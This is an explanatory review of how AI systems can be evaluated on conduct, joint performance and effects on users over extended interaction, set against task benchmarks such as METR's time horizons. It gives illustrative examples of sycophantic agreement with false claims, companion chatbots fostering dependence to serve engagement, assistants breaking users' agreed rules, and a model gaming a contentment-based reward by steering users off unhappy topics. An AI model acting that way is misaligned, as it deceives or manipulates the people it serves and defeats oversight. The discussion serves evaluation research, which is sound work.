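# Relational and cooperative measures of AI systems over extended interaction, compared with task benchmarks

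## What relational measures assess and how they differ from task benchmarks

A relational measure scores how an AI system conducts an interaction with a partner over time. The partner is usually a person but can be another AI system. A session is one uninterrupted conversation, and an extended interaction is either a long session or a series of them. An evaluator might score whether the system keeps to what it and its partner agreed last week, whether it follows the customs of the office or classroom where people use it, or whether it notices that it has misunderstood a request.

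Task benchmarks, which are more familiar than relational measures, are fixed sets of problems scored by whether the system's final output or end state is correct. The system receives an input, such as a mathematics question or software with a known fault, and produces an output, such as an answer or a changed set of files. The scoring rule may be an answer key or a program that runs the repaired software and checks that it works.

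Because this design keeps the inputs and the rule fixed, evaluators can compare two systems directly, another laboratory can repeat the test, and a program can grade thousands of answers cheaply. Xuan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science*, want to keep such tests wherever the capability in question does not involve interaction. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a group of nine countries and the European Union, also credits automated tests with scale and consistency, but warns that automation can push evaluators towards whatever a machine can score easily. A machine can check a sum more easily than it can check whether an assistant kept a promise from ten days ago.

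Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026) argue in *Machine Psychometrics* that fixed items and isolated trials are poorly suited to assessing ongoing work. Over weeks of collaboration, trust changes, roles develop, and earlier statements create expectations. None of this happens in a test that starts afresh with every question.

### Shared context, shared norms and adaptation

Shared context is what both partners can take for granted because of their earlier interactions. Suppose the manager of a small charity tells an assistant on Monday that "the Leeds report" means the March draft, not the published version. When she asks on Thursday for a summary of the Leeds report, an assistant that has kept the shared context summarizes the draft.

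Shared norms are expectations about how the partners should behave towards each other. The partners may state them, as when the manager asks to see every email to a donor before it goes out. Norms may also come with the type of relationship, and these are called relational norms. For example, a student who asks a tutor about a homework problem expects a hint rather than the finished solution.

Cooperative adaptation means changing behavior in response to a particular partner in a way that makes the joint activity go better. For example, when someone new to spreadsheets gets lost because an assistant lists six steps at once, the assistant starts giving one step at a time. Requiring that the activity improve excludes sycophancy, in which a system affirms or pleases a user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests, such as by praising bad work.

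Psychologists studied how human partners manage this long before chatbots. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) defines common ground as the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that two people share and know they share. If the assistant finds the manager's preference for the March draft in her notes, but she doesn't know it looked, they both have the information but it is not yet common ground.

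Clark and Brennan describe how people build common ground in conversation. Each contribution has a presentation phase, in which one partner offers an utterance, and an acceptance phase, in which the other gives evidence of having understood it. Until the acceptance phase is over, the listener may have missed the utterance, noticed it without catching the words, or caught the words without grasping what the speaker meant. In one recorded conversation, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She is unsure of the last words and repeats them as a question, then answers no after he confirms them. On Clark and Brennan's account, Alan had uttered his question but had not yet succeeded in asking it when Barbara repeated his words.

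Barbara's query begins a repair, the process of noticing and correcting a misunderstanding. The term also covers noticing and correcting a breach of an agreement, such as emailing a donor without the manager's approval.

Partners need more evidence of understanding for some tasks than for others. Clark and Brennan's grounding criterion is mutual belief that the listener has understood well enough for current purposes. A telephone number has to be exact, and in the British directory-enquiry calls they cite, customers repeated the number back more than 70% of the time. A nod is enough for a casual remark. An AI system can print "Understood" and then open the wrong report, so an evaluator learns more from its next action than from the acknowledgment.

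People also try to keep their combined effort low. *Referring as a collaborative process* (Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, 1986) describes how partners repair, expand or replace a description of an object until both accept it. They can then reuse that description. If one partner forgets it, the other has to repeat the work, which is a good reason to count repeated corrections.

### Evaluation as a mapping from evidence to judgments

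Xuan and colleagues give a compact formal account of what changes when an evaluation involves interaction. They treat any evaluation as a mapping

E: X → Y

where X is the evidence that the evaluator admits and Y is the range of possible judgments, such as a score, a ranking, a pass or fail, or a written diagnosis. E is the procedure that takes the evaluator from the evidence to the judgment.

In a task benchmark, X usually contains final answers or end states, and E checks each against a reference. In an interactive evaluation, X contains trajectories, which are full records of an interaction, including both parties' actions and the states they produce. E also changes, because the evaluators must decide which properties of the record count, such as completion, efficiency, recovery after an error, honesty about uncertainty, and cooperation.

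A richer X doesn't help if E doesn't use it. If E depends only on the last entry of each trajectory, any two trajectories with the same last entry get the same score, regardless of what came before. Xuan and colleagues charted a selection of prominent interactive benchmarks and found that many recorded the whole interaction but judged only final success. Few scored recovery from mistakes. Because the chart is not a census, it shows a tendency but can't give a rate for the field.

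They also propose a test for whether a setting is interactive. The system must deal with something outside itself, what it encounters next must depend at least partly on what it did before, and that dependence must matter for the evaluation. A scripted dialogue fails because the evaluator's messages are prepared in advance, so the next message stays the same even if the system misreads the current one. A short task with a single database query can pass if the result changes what the system has to deal with afterwards. Private reasoning before an answer does not qualify on its own, because nothing outside the system responds to it.

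A scripted dialogue can show whether a system remembers the fourth message at the nineteenth. But it isn't useful for studying how the system responds to a partner's objections, because the scriptwriter can only include objections to mistakes they foresaw.

Interactive tests are harder to run and reproduce than task benchmarks. Evaluators need a partner for the system, either a person or a simulated user, which is a language model instructed to play the human. Often they also need an automated judge, a language model that scores the transcript against stated criteria. Runs are long, and evaluators have to repeat them. Small differences in the available tools or the number of retries can change the course of an interaction, so two laboratories may think they are running the same benchmark while measuring different things. Xuan and colleagues conclude that the evidence should match the claim,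 so a task score is enough to support a claim about completion, but a claim about coordination needs a record of how the system and its partner coordinated. Theirs is a position paper, though, and it does not establish that trajectory scores predict anything useful that task scores miss.

### Long tasks and long interactions

The length of a task is a separate matter from the length of an interaction. The best-known measure of task length comes from METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI models and introduced its "time horizon" in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks and records how long they take. For each AI model it then fits a curve for the probability p of success on a task that takes a human expert time t:

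p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b log t)))

Analysts fit a and b to the model's results. The 50% time horizon is the t at which p equals one half, where log t = a/b. A model with a two-hour horizon has about a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a human expert two hours.

The two hours describe the difficulty of the task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that AI agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. It describes the tasks as self-contained and well specified, with success criteria that a program can check, and notes that most jobs involve dealing with other people.

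In a January note on the limits of the time-horizon measure, METR (2026) wrote that the suite had no tasks with multi-turn human interaction. According to the note, the suite cannot settle whether a model with a three-year horizon would replace an employee who gets ordinary feedback from a manager or one who gets none.

METR has since moved to longer and less tidy tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November. METR still measures a task's difficulty by how long humans take to complete it, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. This expert scoring goes well beyond checking work against an answer key, but it still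 judges a finished product.

The time a task takes humans is an uneven measure even of its difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They found that among tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI. Raising an AI system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

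Counting steps does not solve the problem either. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run of 98 actions over 22 minutes that made only two changes to the outside world, a renamed account and a message to the wrong person. The paper also distinguishes the length a task requires from the length of the actual run, since repeated failures can stretch twenty operations to eighty. Conversations can grow in the same way, so fifty turns may reflect a rich collaboration or a single unresolved misunderstanding.

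An interaction is long in a useful sense when later exchanges depend on earlier ones. METR applies a similar rule to tasks, counting a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. By the same reasoning, a thousand unrelated questions from one person would be a poor test of extended interaction, and a better test would be a ten-minute job every Friday with rules that carry over from week to week.

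### Two assistants with the same task score

Suppose the charity manager gives the same ten weekly tasks to two assistants and records everything that happens. The figures in this example are invented.

| Over ten weeks (invented figures) | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Corrections she had to repeat | 12 | 2 |
| Agreed rules broken | 4 | 0 |

A task benchmark uses only the ten end states as evidence, so both assistants score 0.9. A relational measure that uses the whole record shows 1.2 repeated corrections per task for A and 0.2 for B, and four broken rules for A and none for B. If each repetition takes the manager three minutes, she has spent 36 minutes repeating corrections to A and 6 minutes repeating them to B.

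A low number of repeated corrections may mean that the assistant remembered, or that the manager gave up and fixed the errors herself. The number of broken rules means little without knowing how many chances the assistant had to break one. A benchmark designer could catch some of A's breaches by writing the manager's rules into the pass condition, so that an unapproved email fails the task. But this would work only for rules the designer knew about beforehand, and the score still wouldn't reflect the repeated corrections. The table also doesn't prove that B has a cooperative quality separate from general ability. A better memory might explain both gaps, and only statistical comparisons across many systems can settle that.

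### Conduct, joint performance and change in the person

Repeated corrections and broken rules are facts about the system's conduct. An evaluator could instead measure joint performance, which is what a person and an AI system achieve together. In the manager's case, that might be the quality of the newsletter, or its quality per hour she spends on it.

A joint result can be high even if the partnership added nothing, so researchers can calculate synergy, the amount by which joint performance exceeds the better of the person alone and the AI alone. Suppose, again with invented scores, that readers give the manager's own newsletter 70 points, the assistant's 75, and their joint effort 80. Synergy is then 5. If the joint effort had earned 72, the manager would have improved on her own work, but synergy would be −3 because the assistant did better without her.

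Working with the assistant may also change the person. After ten weeks, the manager may write better newsletters unaided, or worse ones because she is out of practice. To find out, an evaluator has to observe her after she stops using the assistant.

An AI system that does well on one measure may do poorly on another. An assistant that takes over all the writing of a manager's newsletter may break no rule and produce a fine newsletter while the manager's own skill declines. A tutor that withholds answers may lower a student's homework mark this week but raise their exam mark. Researchers disagree about what evaluations should measure.

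A guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science distinguishes capability evaluations, which test performance on tasks, from propensity evaluations and human uplift studies. Propensity evaluations estimate how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. Human uplift studies test whether a system improves a person's ability to do something compared with, for example, an internet search. The guide mainly covers capability evaluations and leaves aside the other two. A score for conduct resembles a propensity evaluation, while a study of joint performance is closer to an uplift study.

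### Reliability and validity

A construct is the property a test is supposed to measure, such as cooperativeness. A measure is reliable if it gives much the same result when repeated under the same conditions. It has construct validity if it measures the property its designers claim it measures. Discriminant validity is evidence that it does not merely measure a different property, such as general capability. Criterion validity is evidence that it predicts an outcome that matters outside the test, such as whether people finish their projects. External validity is how well its results hold under real conditions.

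A measure can be reliable without being valid. The count of repeated corrections might be the same each time the manager ran the trial and still depend more on her patience than on the assistant.

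## Proposals for what should be measured

Evaluators have to decide what a relational measure should measure before they can check whether it is valid. Some researchers want to score how well the system's conduct fits its role. Others want to score what a person and the system achieve together, or how the person changes. Most of this work is theory and position papers, so it gives reasons for measuring each thing but little evidence that the measures would work.

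### Conduct that fits a role

People judge the same act differently depending on the relationship. A parent who could easily feed their hungry child but doesn't will face harsh criticism, while a restaurant owner who turns away someone who can't pay may face little or none. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* to argue that what counts as cooperative behavior from an AI system also depends on its relationship with the person.

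The Relational Norms model describes four cooperative functions. Care means giving help in response to need, without expecting anything specific in return. Transaction means exchanging benefits fairly, so that neither partner exploits the other. Hierarchy coordinates partners who have unequal authority. Mating covers finding and keeping a sexual partner. Each type of relationship has its own norms, which can require or forbid each function, strongly or weakly. Friends are usually expected to care for each other without keeping track of favors. A boss and an employee exchange work for pay under a hierarchy, and the norms of that relationship forbid mating.

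The model began as a theory of human relationships, and its main evidence comes from studies of them. In earlier studies, Earp and colleagues measured these norms in a US sample and used them to predict how people would judge acts in different relationships. The norms predicted those judgments better than genetic relatedness, social closeness or interdependence did. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Interaction*, by Reinecke, Kappes and colleagues, examines the separate question of whether people apply the same norms to AI, using a sample of 432 US adults.

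The verdict depends on the role. Suppose someone types, "The hall costs £900 and tickets are £12. How many do we have to sell to break even?" and the system replies, "Which number would you divide by which?"

If the system is a tutor, this is a good reply. The student has accepted the tutor's authority over the pace of the lesson, which is the hierarchy function. Care requires the tutor to respond to the student's need to be able to solve problems of this kind. The answer "75" would not meet that need.

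Now suppose the system is an assistant and the user is an event organizer who has to give her committee a figure in five minutes. The hierarchy is reversed, because she gives the instructions. She needs the number itself. The question wastes her time and ignores what she asked for, so the right reply is "75".

The text is identical in both cases, so an automated judge that sees only the transcript cannot score this reply correctly. In the notation of Xuan and colleagues, the evidence X must therefore include the role.

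Earp and colleagues give a harder case, in which a user tells a chatbot that they are lonely and depressed and have nobody to talk to. The chatbot declines to discuss the user's personal life, changes the subject and recommends looking for other resources. Earp and colleagues suggest that this response would seem inappropriate from a mental health screener but might be a sensible limit for a maths tutor. This seems too lenient on the tutor, since most schools would expect a human maths teacher to do more than change the subject. Some duties probably hold in every role, and a measure of role fit would have to include them.

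Turning the model into a score raises other difficulties. The model describes people's expectations in a society, and Earp and colleagues state that it doesn't establish whether those expectations are good. A system could score well by conforming to an unfair hierarchy. Expectations also vary between cultures, so the same deferential reply may be polite in one country and odd in another. A general-purpose chatbot can switch from tutor to assistant within minutes, so the evaluator has to decide when the role changed. Researchers who study normative competence, the ability to infer and follow the norms of a group, face a similar problem when a system moves between groups.

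AI systems also differ from the people who usually fill these roles. A human friend's need for sleep limits late-night calls, but a chatbot has no such need. Earp and colleagues also point out that a company shapes every such relationship. A companion chatbot's messages may fit the norms of friendship while serving the company's interest in keeping the user online, and an evaluator who reads only the messages would miss this.

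### Preferences and harms that develop over time

A role gives the evaluator a fairly steady standard, but a long relationship can change what the user wants. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) start from this possibility in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*. Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, have often assumed for convenience that those goals are stable and exist before the interaction begins. Kirk and colleagues argue that human preferences are neither stable nor fully formed before the interaction. They propose socioaffective alignment, which concerns how a system behaves within the social and psychological setting that it and its user create together.

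One account describes an ongoing relationship as one in which each partner's behavior affects the other's outcomes (interdependence), the relationship would lose its character if someone else took a partner's place (irreplaceability), and past actions influence later ones (continuity). On this account, the user's perception of the relationship is what matters, whether or not the AI system feels anything, and that perception is expected to strengthen as systems adapt to individual users and take on more tasks for them.

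Satisfaction ratings are hard to interpret when an AI system can change its user's preferences. A man who sees friends two evenings a week might start talking to a companion chatbot and rate it 6 out of 10 in the first week. Three months later, he might no longer see his friends and rate the chatbot 9. He now prefers the chatbot more, but judged by his original preferences, it has led him to give up something he valued. The two ratings can't show whether the chatbot has been good for him, because it helped form the preferences behind the second one.

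Kirk and colleagues draw on basic psychological needs for a standard that depends less on what the user wants at a given moment. But an evaluator needs a good reason to override the man's own rating. People also change their minds for the better, and he may have been glad to leave those friends behind.

Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems*, examine harms that build up across many exchanges. They call their approach interactional ethics. In one of their examples, a college student talks to an AI companion every day for months. Each reply would pass a standard safety check, yet the system gradually shapes the student's decisions and emotional dependence. They argue that most safety tests miss such harms because they use single replies, treat all users as alike, and measure what a model can do rather than how it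 affects people.

One proposal is to trace a causal path from a property of the model, through its behavior, to an effect on the user, since finding manipulative language in a transcript does not establish that it changed anyone's decision. For example, an evaluator who suspects that a very empathetic chatbot makes people put off seeing a doctor would need to measure both how empathetic its replies are and when users seek help.

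Ibrahim and colleagues think that once an experiment with people has confirmed the link, evaluators can often return to an inexpensive static test that measures only the behavior. This approach is sensible, but the validity of a conduct score would then depend largely on the earlier evidence about people, which evaluators would have to renew if users or systems changed much.

### What a person and a system achieve together

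Other researchers would judge a human-AI partnership by its results. *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game* (Haupt and Brynjolfsson, 2025) calls for more "centaur evaluations", in which a human and an AI system solve a task jointly. In chess, a centaur is a team of a human player and a computer program. Haupt and Brynjolfsson argue that such tests would push developers towards systems that augment people instead of replacing them. They also think the tests would measure qualities such as helpfulness directly, since a person has to use the help. Brynjolfsson had already questioned the goal of human-like AI in *The Turing Trap* (2022).

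A centaur evaluation has to specify who takes part and with what training, what the person and the system can see and do, and how the evaluator scores the result. The project's page, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, borrows a production function from economics to compare models:

Y = fᵢ(K, L)

Here K is the budget of tokens or computing power, L is the number of minutes of human time, and Y is the performance of a team that uses model i. With L at zero, the function gives the AI's performance alone, and with K at zero it gives the person's. In this notation, synergy is

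fᵢ(K, L) − max{fᵢ(0, L), fᵢ(K, 0)}.

An evaluator can also report the marginal value of human time, ∂fᵢ/∂L, which is how much the team's score rises when the person spends one more minute.

In a hypothetical example, model M scores 60 alone and 75 with ten minutes of human help, while model N scores 70 alone and 72 with the same help. A task benchmark that tests the models alone ranks N first. If the scores rise in a straight line, M gains 1.5 points a minute and N gains 0.2, so M overtakes N after about 7.7 minutes. N is therefore the better choice for someone who can spare five minutes, but M is better for someone who can spare ten.

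A large gain per minute does not always indicate a good partner, because the person may be repairing poor work. If the person could score 75 in ten minutes without any AI, M has contributed nothing, so the human-only baseline is essential.

In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue against what they call the replacement paradigm, in which researchers consider a problem solved when an AI system working alone beats a human baseline. In their account, technologies that complement workers tend to raise productivity and create new tasks, while those that substitute for workers can lower wages and widen inequality. They argue that benchmarks that reward working without people will produce more substitution than society should want, because benchmarks influence what developers build.

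The economic premise is familiar, but the claim that benchmarks shape products is less secure. Developers also automate work because customers pay them to, and changing the benchmark wouldn't remove that demand. Kulveit and colleagues note that economic models of the direction of technology seldom examine details such as leaderboards, so this part of their argument has little direct support.

A team score, fᵢ(K, L), might not favor augmentation, because a developer can raise it by making the system better at working alone and leaving the person less to do. If systems were ranked by synergy instead, a developer could gain by making the system worse at working alone. When the AI is already better than the person, lowering the AI's solo score increases synergy as long as the team score stays the same. Evaluators would need to report the solo scores, the team score and the human time together,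 without making any one of them the headline result.

Kulveit and colleagues also make an argument that doesn't depend on economics. They cite work by Bansal and co-authors showing that maximizing an AI system's accuracy can make a human-AI team perform worse, because people struggle to predict how a complex model will behave. If a system makes fewer mistakes but its user can no longer tell when to check it, the team may miss more mistakes, which a test of the system alone couldn't detect.

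Besides the team's output, their proposed metrics cover the user's learning, mental effort, sense of control and ability to rely on the AI when appropriate, as well as common ground and recovery from misunderstandings. As a first step, they suggest using real problems from open-source projects to compare four conditions: a software developer alone, an AI alone, the two working together in real time, and the two working together at different times. *CentaurEval* (2025), a coding benchmark, already compares people alone, AI alone and the two together.

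Aristidou, writing in *MIT Technology Review* in March 2026, proposes widening the unit of measurement again, from a person with a system to the teams and workflows that an AI system joins, and following them for longer. According to a summary in AInauten News' *AI benchmarks are broken. Here's what we need instead*, the article criticizes contests between AI and individual humans because they don't capture how AI performs in complex workplaces. In a hospital department, for example, an assistant could save each doctor ten minutes of note-taking but make the nurses spend more than that checking the notes. A study of doctors alone would miss the nurses' extra work. But a wider unit makes it harder to attribute a change to the AI system, because a department also hires staff, changes its procedures and has busy winters.

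### How the person changes

In *Long-term Measurements*, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) propose studying AI models as interventions, much as a trial studies a new drug, using tools from the behavioral sciences to measure their effects on people. They are interested in changes in users' social lives, emotions, thinking skills, beliefs and mental health, particularly changes that appear only after prolonged use.

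Elapsed time is central to their proposal. They imagine a user who raises signs of mental health difficulties ten times. This might be curiosity if it happens within one conversation, but might indicate a more serious problem if it is spread over ten weekly sessions. An evaluator who counts words or turns would treat the two cases alike because the amount of text is similar. Records of extended interaction therefore need dates, and ideally some information about what else happened in the person's life between sessions.

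Mitchell and colleagues reject using human psychological scales to diagnose the traits of AI models. Psychologists developed these scales for people, and a model's text resembles human behavior only superficially. For example, a model can answer "agree" to the questionnaire item "I make friends easily", but it has no friendships for the answer to describe.

Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, of the company Evolutionairy AI, propose measuring the AI system itself and giving each system a profile they call a Machine Mindprint. The profile includes whether the system's confidence matches its accuracy, whether it resists suggestion, whether it stays stable across contexts and whether its behavior drifts over time. They want a profile because a ranking can hide that the more accurate of two systems is also the more suggestible. They treat AI systems as "psychometric subjects" without assuming that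 the systems have minds or feelings.

Mitchell and colleagues object to scales built for people, whereas Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin mostly want to borrow and adapt statistical methods, so their disagreement is narrower than it first appears. One of these methods is signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell two things apart from a general readiness to say yes.

Suppose an evaluator tells an assistant 200 times that it agreed to something last week, and half of these claims are true. Let H be the share of true claims that the assistant accepts and F the share of false claims that it accepts. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. Then

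d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

where d′ measures how well the assistant distinguishes true claims from false ones, and c measures its bias. A negative c means a lean towards agreeing. Suppose assistant A accepts 84% of the true claims and 16% of the false ones, which gives a d′ of about 2.0 and a c of 0. Assistant B accepts 98% and 50%, which gives a d′ of about 2.1 and a c of about −1.0. The two are about equally good at telling real agreements from invented ones, but B is far readier to go along with the user. Its problem looks more like sycophancy than poor memory.

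This calculation doesn't require B to have a personality, so the objection to human scales mostly doesn't apply. It also doesn't establish whether B's readiness to agree harms anyone, which requires evidence about users, as Mitchell and colleagues insist. A measure of suggestibility could provide evidence for the middle step in the causal path that Ibrahim and colleagues describe, and a study of users could provide evidence for the last step.

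Measuring users has its own problems. People often misreport their own states, and many won't complete a questionnaire every week for months. Mitchell and colleagues are interested in models that estimate a person's state from their messages, but warn that such estimates can be invalid. A user may feel low and never mention it. They also note that companies hold most long-term records of chatbot use and that many established scales have a Western bias.

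They would eventually like to use these measures in training, by rewarding models for good long-term effects. This seems risky until the estimates are much better. If the reward depends on how contented a user's messages sound, a model could earn it by steering the user away from unhappy subjects. Kulveit and colleagues argue more generally that researchers should know what a signal from the logs measures before optimizing for it.

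Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, put change in the person into a formula. They let C(u, G, D, t) stand for the capability of a user u who is pursuing a goal G in a setting D at time t. C is a list of indicators, such as the quality of decisions, retention of what the user learned, and safety. The utility of an AI system y is

U(u, G, y, D, t) = C_after(u, G, y, D, t) − C_before(u, G, D, t).

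Evaluators can define C_before as the person's capability before they first used the system if they are studying lasting change, or as what the person can do unaided at the same point in time if they are studying immediate assistance.

Measuring immediate assistance can give a very different result from measuring lasting change in a user's unaided skill. In an invented example, an engineer scores 60 unaided and 80 with a new coding assistant. Six months later she still scores 80 with it, but only 50 without it. Her lasting change is a loss of 10 points, yet the immediate assistance has risen from 20 points to 30, entirely because she has lost skill. A company that tracked only assistance would report that the tool was becoming more valuable.

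A before-and-after difference also includes the effects of everything else that happened in that time. If similar engineers without the assistant improved from 60 to 65 over the same six months, the better estimate of the assistant's effect on her unaided skill is −15. Mondal and Bhardwaj describe utility as a counterfactual change, and researchers usually estimate such a change with a comparison group like this one.

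Mondal and Bhardwaj illustrate their framework with a fictional company deciding whether to give an assistant called DevAssist to 5,000 engineers. The vendor reports an 89% score on a coding benchmark and 32% faster completion of work tickets. They propose that the company set out the goals of senior engineers, junior engineers, security engineers, managers and end users, and measure utility for each group. A senior engineer might save time on routine work while a junior one loses the practice they need to become senior, and an average over both would hide this difference.

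They support their view that benchmarks predict usefulness poorly with more than two dozen examples from medicine, education, law and software. In one, a widely used system for predicting sepsis had strong internal results but missed 67% of sepsis cases after deployment. The examples illustrate well how a benchmark can mislead, but because they are examples of failure, they can't indicate how often failures happen. The sepsis system is also a prediction model that doesn't generate text or converse, so it gives only indirect evidence about generative AI.

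### One trainee and three assistants

The same system can meet one of these standards and fail another. Suppose a translation agency gives a trainee three assistants to try and tells each to work under her direction. Her unaided score is 70 before she tries each one. Assistant P rewrites whole passages, including some she told it to leave alone, and flags the sentences it is unsure about. Assistant Q does exactly what she asks. Assistant R gives her hints even when she asks for a finished correction.

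| After a month with each (invented figures) | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| System's score working alone | 84 | 88 | 80 |
| Instructions broken, out of 20 | 5 | 0 | 8 |
| Score of trainee and system together | 92 | 89 | 83 |
| Change in trainee's unaided score | −4 | 0 | +8 |

A task benchmark and a measure of conduct in the assistant's role both rank Q first. Joint performance ranks P first, because the trainee resolves the doubts P flags. Change in the person ranks R first. Even the two ways of reporting joint work rank Q and R differently, since Q has the higher combined score but R has the higher synergy (3, compared with 1 for Q).

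If the agency had installed the systems as tutors, the ranking on conduct could reverse, because R's hints would fit the role and Q's finished corrections would violate it. None of these rankings is mistaken. The agency has reason to choose P if it has a deadline on Friday, and R if it wants a skilled translator in two years. A single relational score would have to be based on one of these purposes, and its users might never find out which.

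### Cost, comparability and values

Proponents of these measures accept that they require many participants and a lot of time. Suppose evaluators want to compare two assistants by how well people score without help after using them. If scores have a standard deviation of 15 points and a difference of 5 points would matter, the evaluators need about 140 people per assistant for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. At an hour a week for ten weeks, the study takes roughly 2,800 hours of participants' time, whereas an automated benchmark can compare the same two systems in an afternoon.

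Kulveit and colleagues reply that researchers can share platforms and recruit participants through existing markets, as clinical trials do. They also point to LMArena, a leaderboard based on public votes on chatbot answers. These precedents help more with recruitment than with follow-up, because a study of skill loss needs the same people to return months later, while a vote takes only a minute.

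Their better reply is to use different tests at different stages. Cheap standalone benchmarks would screen for basic capability, simulated users would help developers refine a design, and tests with real participants would come shortly before deployment. They compare this with self-driving cars, which need thorough standalone tests even though they will share the road with human drivers. They object that the field treats standalone performance as the only thing worth testing, but they don't want to abandon standalone tests. Haupt and Brynjolfsson likewise want centaur evaluations to become more common, and Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin say that their profiles complete benchmarks without replacing them. The proponents largely agree on this point.

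Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that simulated users are not enough on their own, because they probably underrepresent fatigue, emotion and the diversity of real people. They seem least suited to studying how people change. A language model can play a student who is losing a skill, but the decline would reflect the script or the model's assumptions, so it wouldn't show whether real students decline.

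Results are also harder to compare when people are part of the test, because a team might do well only because the evaluator happened to recruit skilled users. Kulveit and colleagues recommend standard protocols, adequate samples and designs in which each participant tries every system, which removes much of the variation between people. They also want evaluators to measure how skilled participants are at working with AI. Having each participant try every system works well for measuring joint performance on separate tasks, but less well for measuring lasting change, because a person who has gained or lost a skill with the first assistant can't start afresh with the second. Studies of lasting change usually need a separate group for each system, and so more people. Developers may also replace a model before a long study of it has finished.

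The objection that relational criteria depend on values is harder to answer. Kulveit and colleagues respond that evaluators can measure good collaboration through observable behaviors, such as how often partners catch errors, and through established questionnaires. This addresses whether evaluators can measure collaboration consistently, but not whose idea of good collaboration they should use. For example, an employer and an employee may disagree about whether an assistant that reports the employee's mistakes is a good partner.

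Mondal and Bhardwaj handle the problem more openly. They keep utility as a list of separate changes, and anyone who needs a single number has to choose weights:

Ũ = Σₖ wₖUₖ

Suppose an assistant raises the quality of someone's finished work by 10 points and lowers their unaided skill by 6. With equal weights, Ũ is +2. If skill counts for 70% and finished work for 30%, Ũ is −1.2, so the same data lead to a different recommendation. Mondal and Bhardwaj warn that "aggregation is itself a form of concealment" and would use the single number only to report results.

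Task benchmarks also depend on values. Someone decided that fixing software without human help was worth scoring and that explaining the fix to a colleague wasn't. People who disagree about that choice can usually still agree on whether the software runs, but they may not agree on whether an assistant was considerate, so values have a larger effect on the score itself in relational measures.

### When the system does better alone

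Partnership might also be temporary. *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Digital Wargaming in Support of Decision-Making* (2024) recounts observations by Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion who promoted centaur chess. At first, the human players handled strategy and the computers handled tactics. As the programs improved, the humans increasingly did "quality control", checking that the computer's moves fitted their plans. If the programs keep improving, a human check will catch fewer errors and may introduce some.

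In the production function, the marginal value of human time falls to zero or below. This weakens the case for joint performance as a goal, because the best team would be one whose human member did nothing. Centaur evaluations would still be useful because they would show whether this is true of a given task, and the answer will differ between tasks. Kulveit and colleagues would add that people remain part of the system when they supervise it or take over at its limits. That is true of driving for now, but companies and governments could change it.

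Measures of a system's conduct and of change in the person using it are less likely to lose their value as systems get better at working alone, because people will still have reasons to care about both. Someone who wants to learn chess gains little from a program that only plays perfect moves, and will need one that can tell why they keep losing their queen. A system that writes better reports than any employee can still break its manager's rules or leave her unable to judge the reports.

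Improvements that raise a system's task scores might also make it better at remembering agreements, inferring its role and noticing when a user is confused. If task scores and conduct are correlated strongly enough, a task benchmark would predict most of the results of a conduct measure at a small fraction of the cost.

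## Scripted and simulated conversations that test continuity

Finding out whether task scores predict conduct takes many conversations with many systems, and these are cheapest to run without a live human partner. Researchers can replay a recorded conversation, generate months of fictional chat history and ask a question at the end, or have the system talk to a simulated user. The methods differ in how much the system's replies affect what happens next.

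### One instruction revealed over several turns

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split problems from existing task benchmarks into "shards" and gave them to models one at a time. The first shard contains the main question, and each of the others adds one detail. In one problem, the main question is how long it will take before a boy called Jay is ready for a snowball fight. The details are that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that 2 melt every 15 minutes, and that he wants 60. A language model proposed the splits, and the researchers checked and edited them so that the shards together held the same information as the original problem.

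A simulated user then reveals at most one shard per turn. It has access to all the shards, picks the one that best fits the conversation so far, and rephrases it. Whenever the tested model offers an answer, the evaluators' software scores it. The conversation ends when an answer is correct or the shards run out.

A model can go wrong by answering before it has all the facts. If it knows only that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, it might answer three hours. If it then learns that eight snowballs melt each hour, it should start again, because Jay gains only 12 an hour and needs five hours. Laban and colleagues found that models often relied too heavily on their earlier wrong answers.

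The model's conduct only slightly affects later turns. If the model asks whether any snowballs melt, the simulated user may mention the melting sooner, but it always supplies the same facts.

The researchers tested 15 models on 600 instructions covering six tasks, such as writing Python functions, querying databases and solving arithmetic problems. They gave each instruction in three ways: in its original form in one message, split into shards listed in one message, and split into shards spread over several turns. Each model attempted each version ten times, which produced more than 200,000 conversations.

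Scores averaged 39% lower over several turns than with the original instruction. Scores with the list were 95.1% of the original scores, so the rewording explains little of the loss. GPT-4.1, for example, got 93.0% of the database queries right with the original instruction, 86.5% with the list, and 46.0% over several turns.

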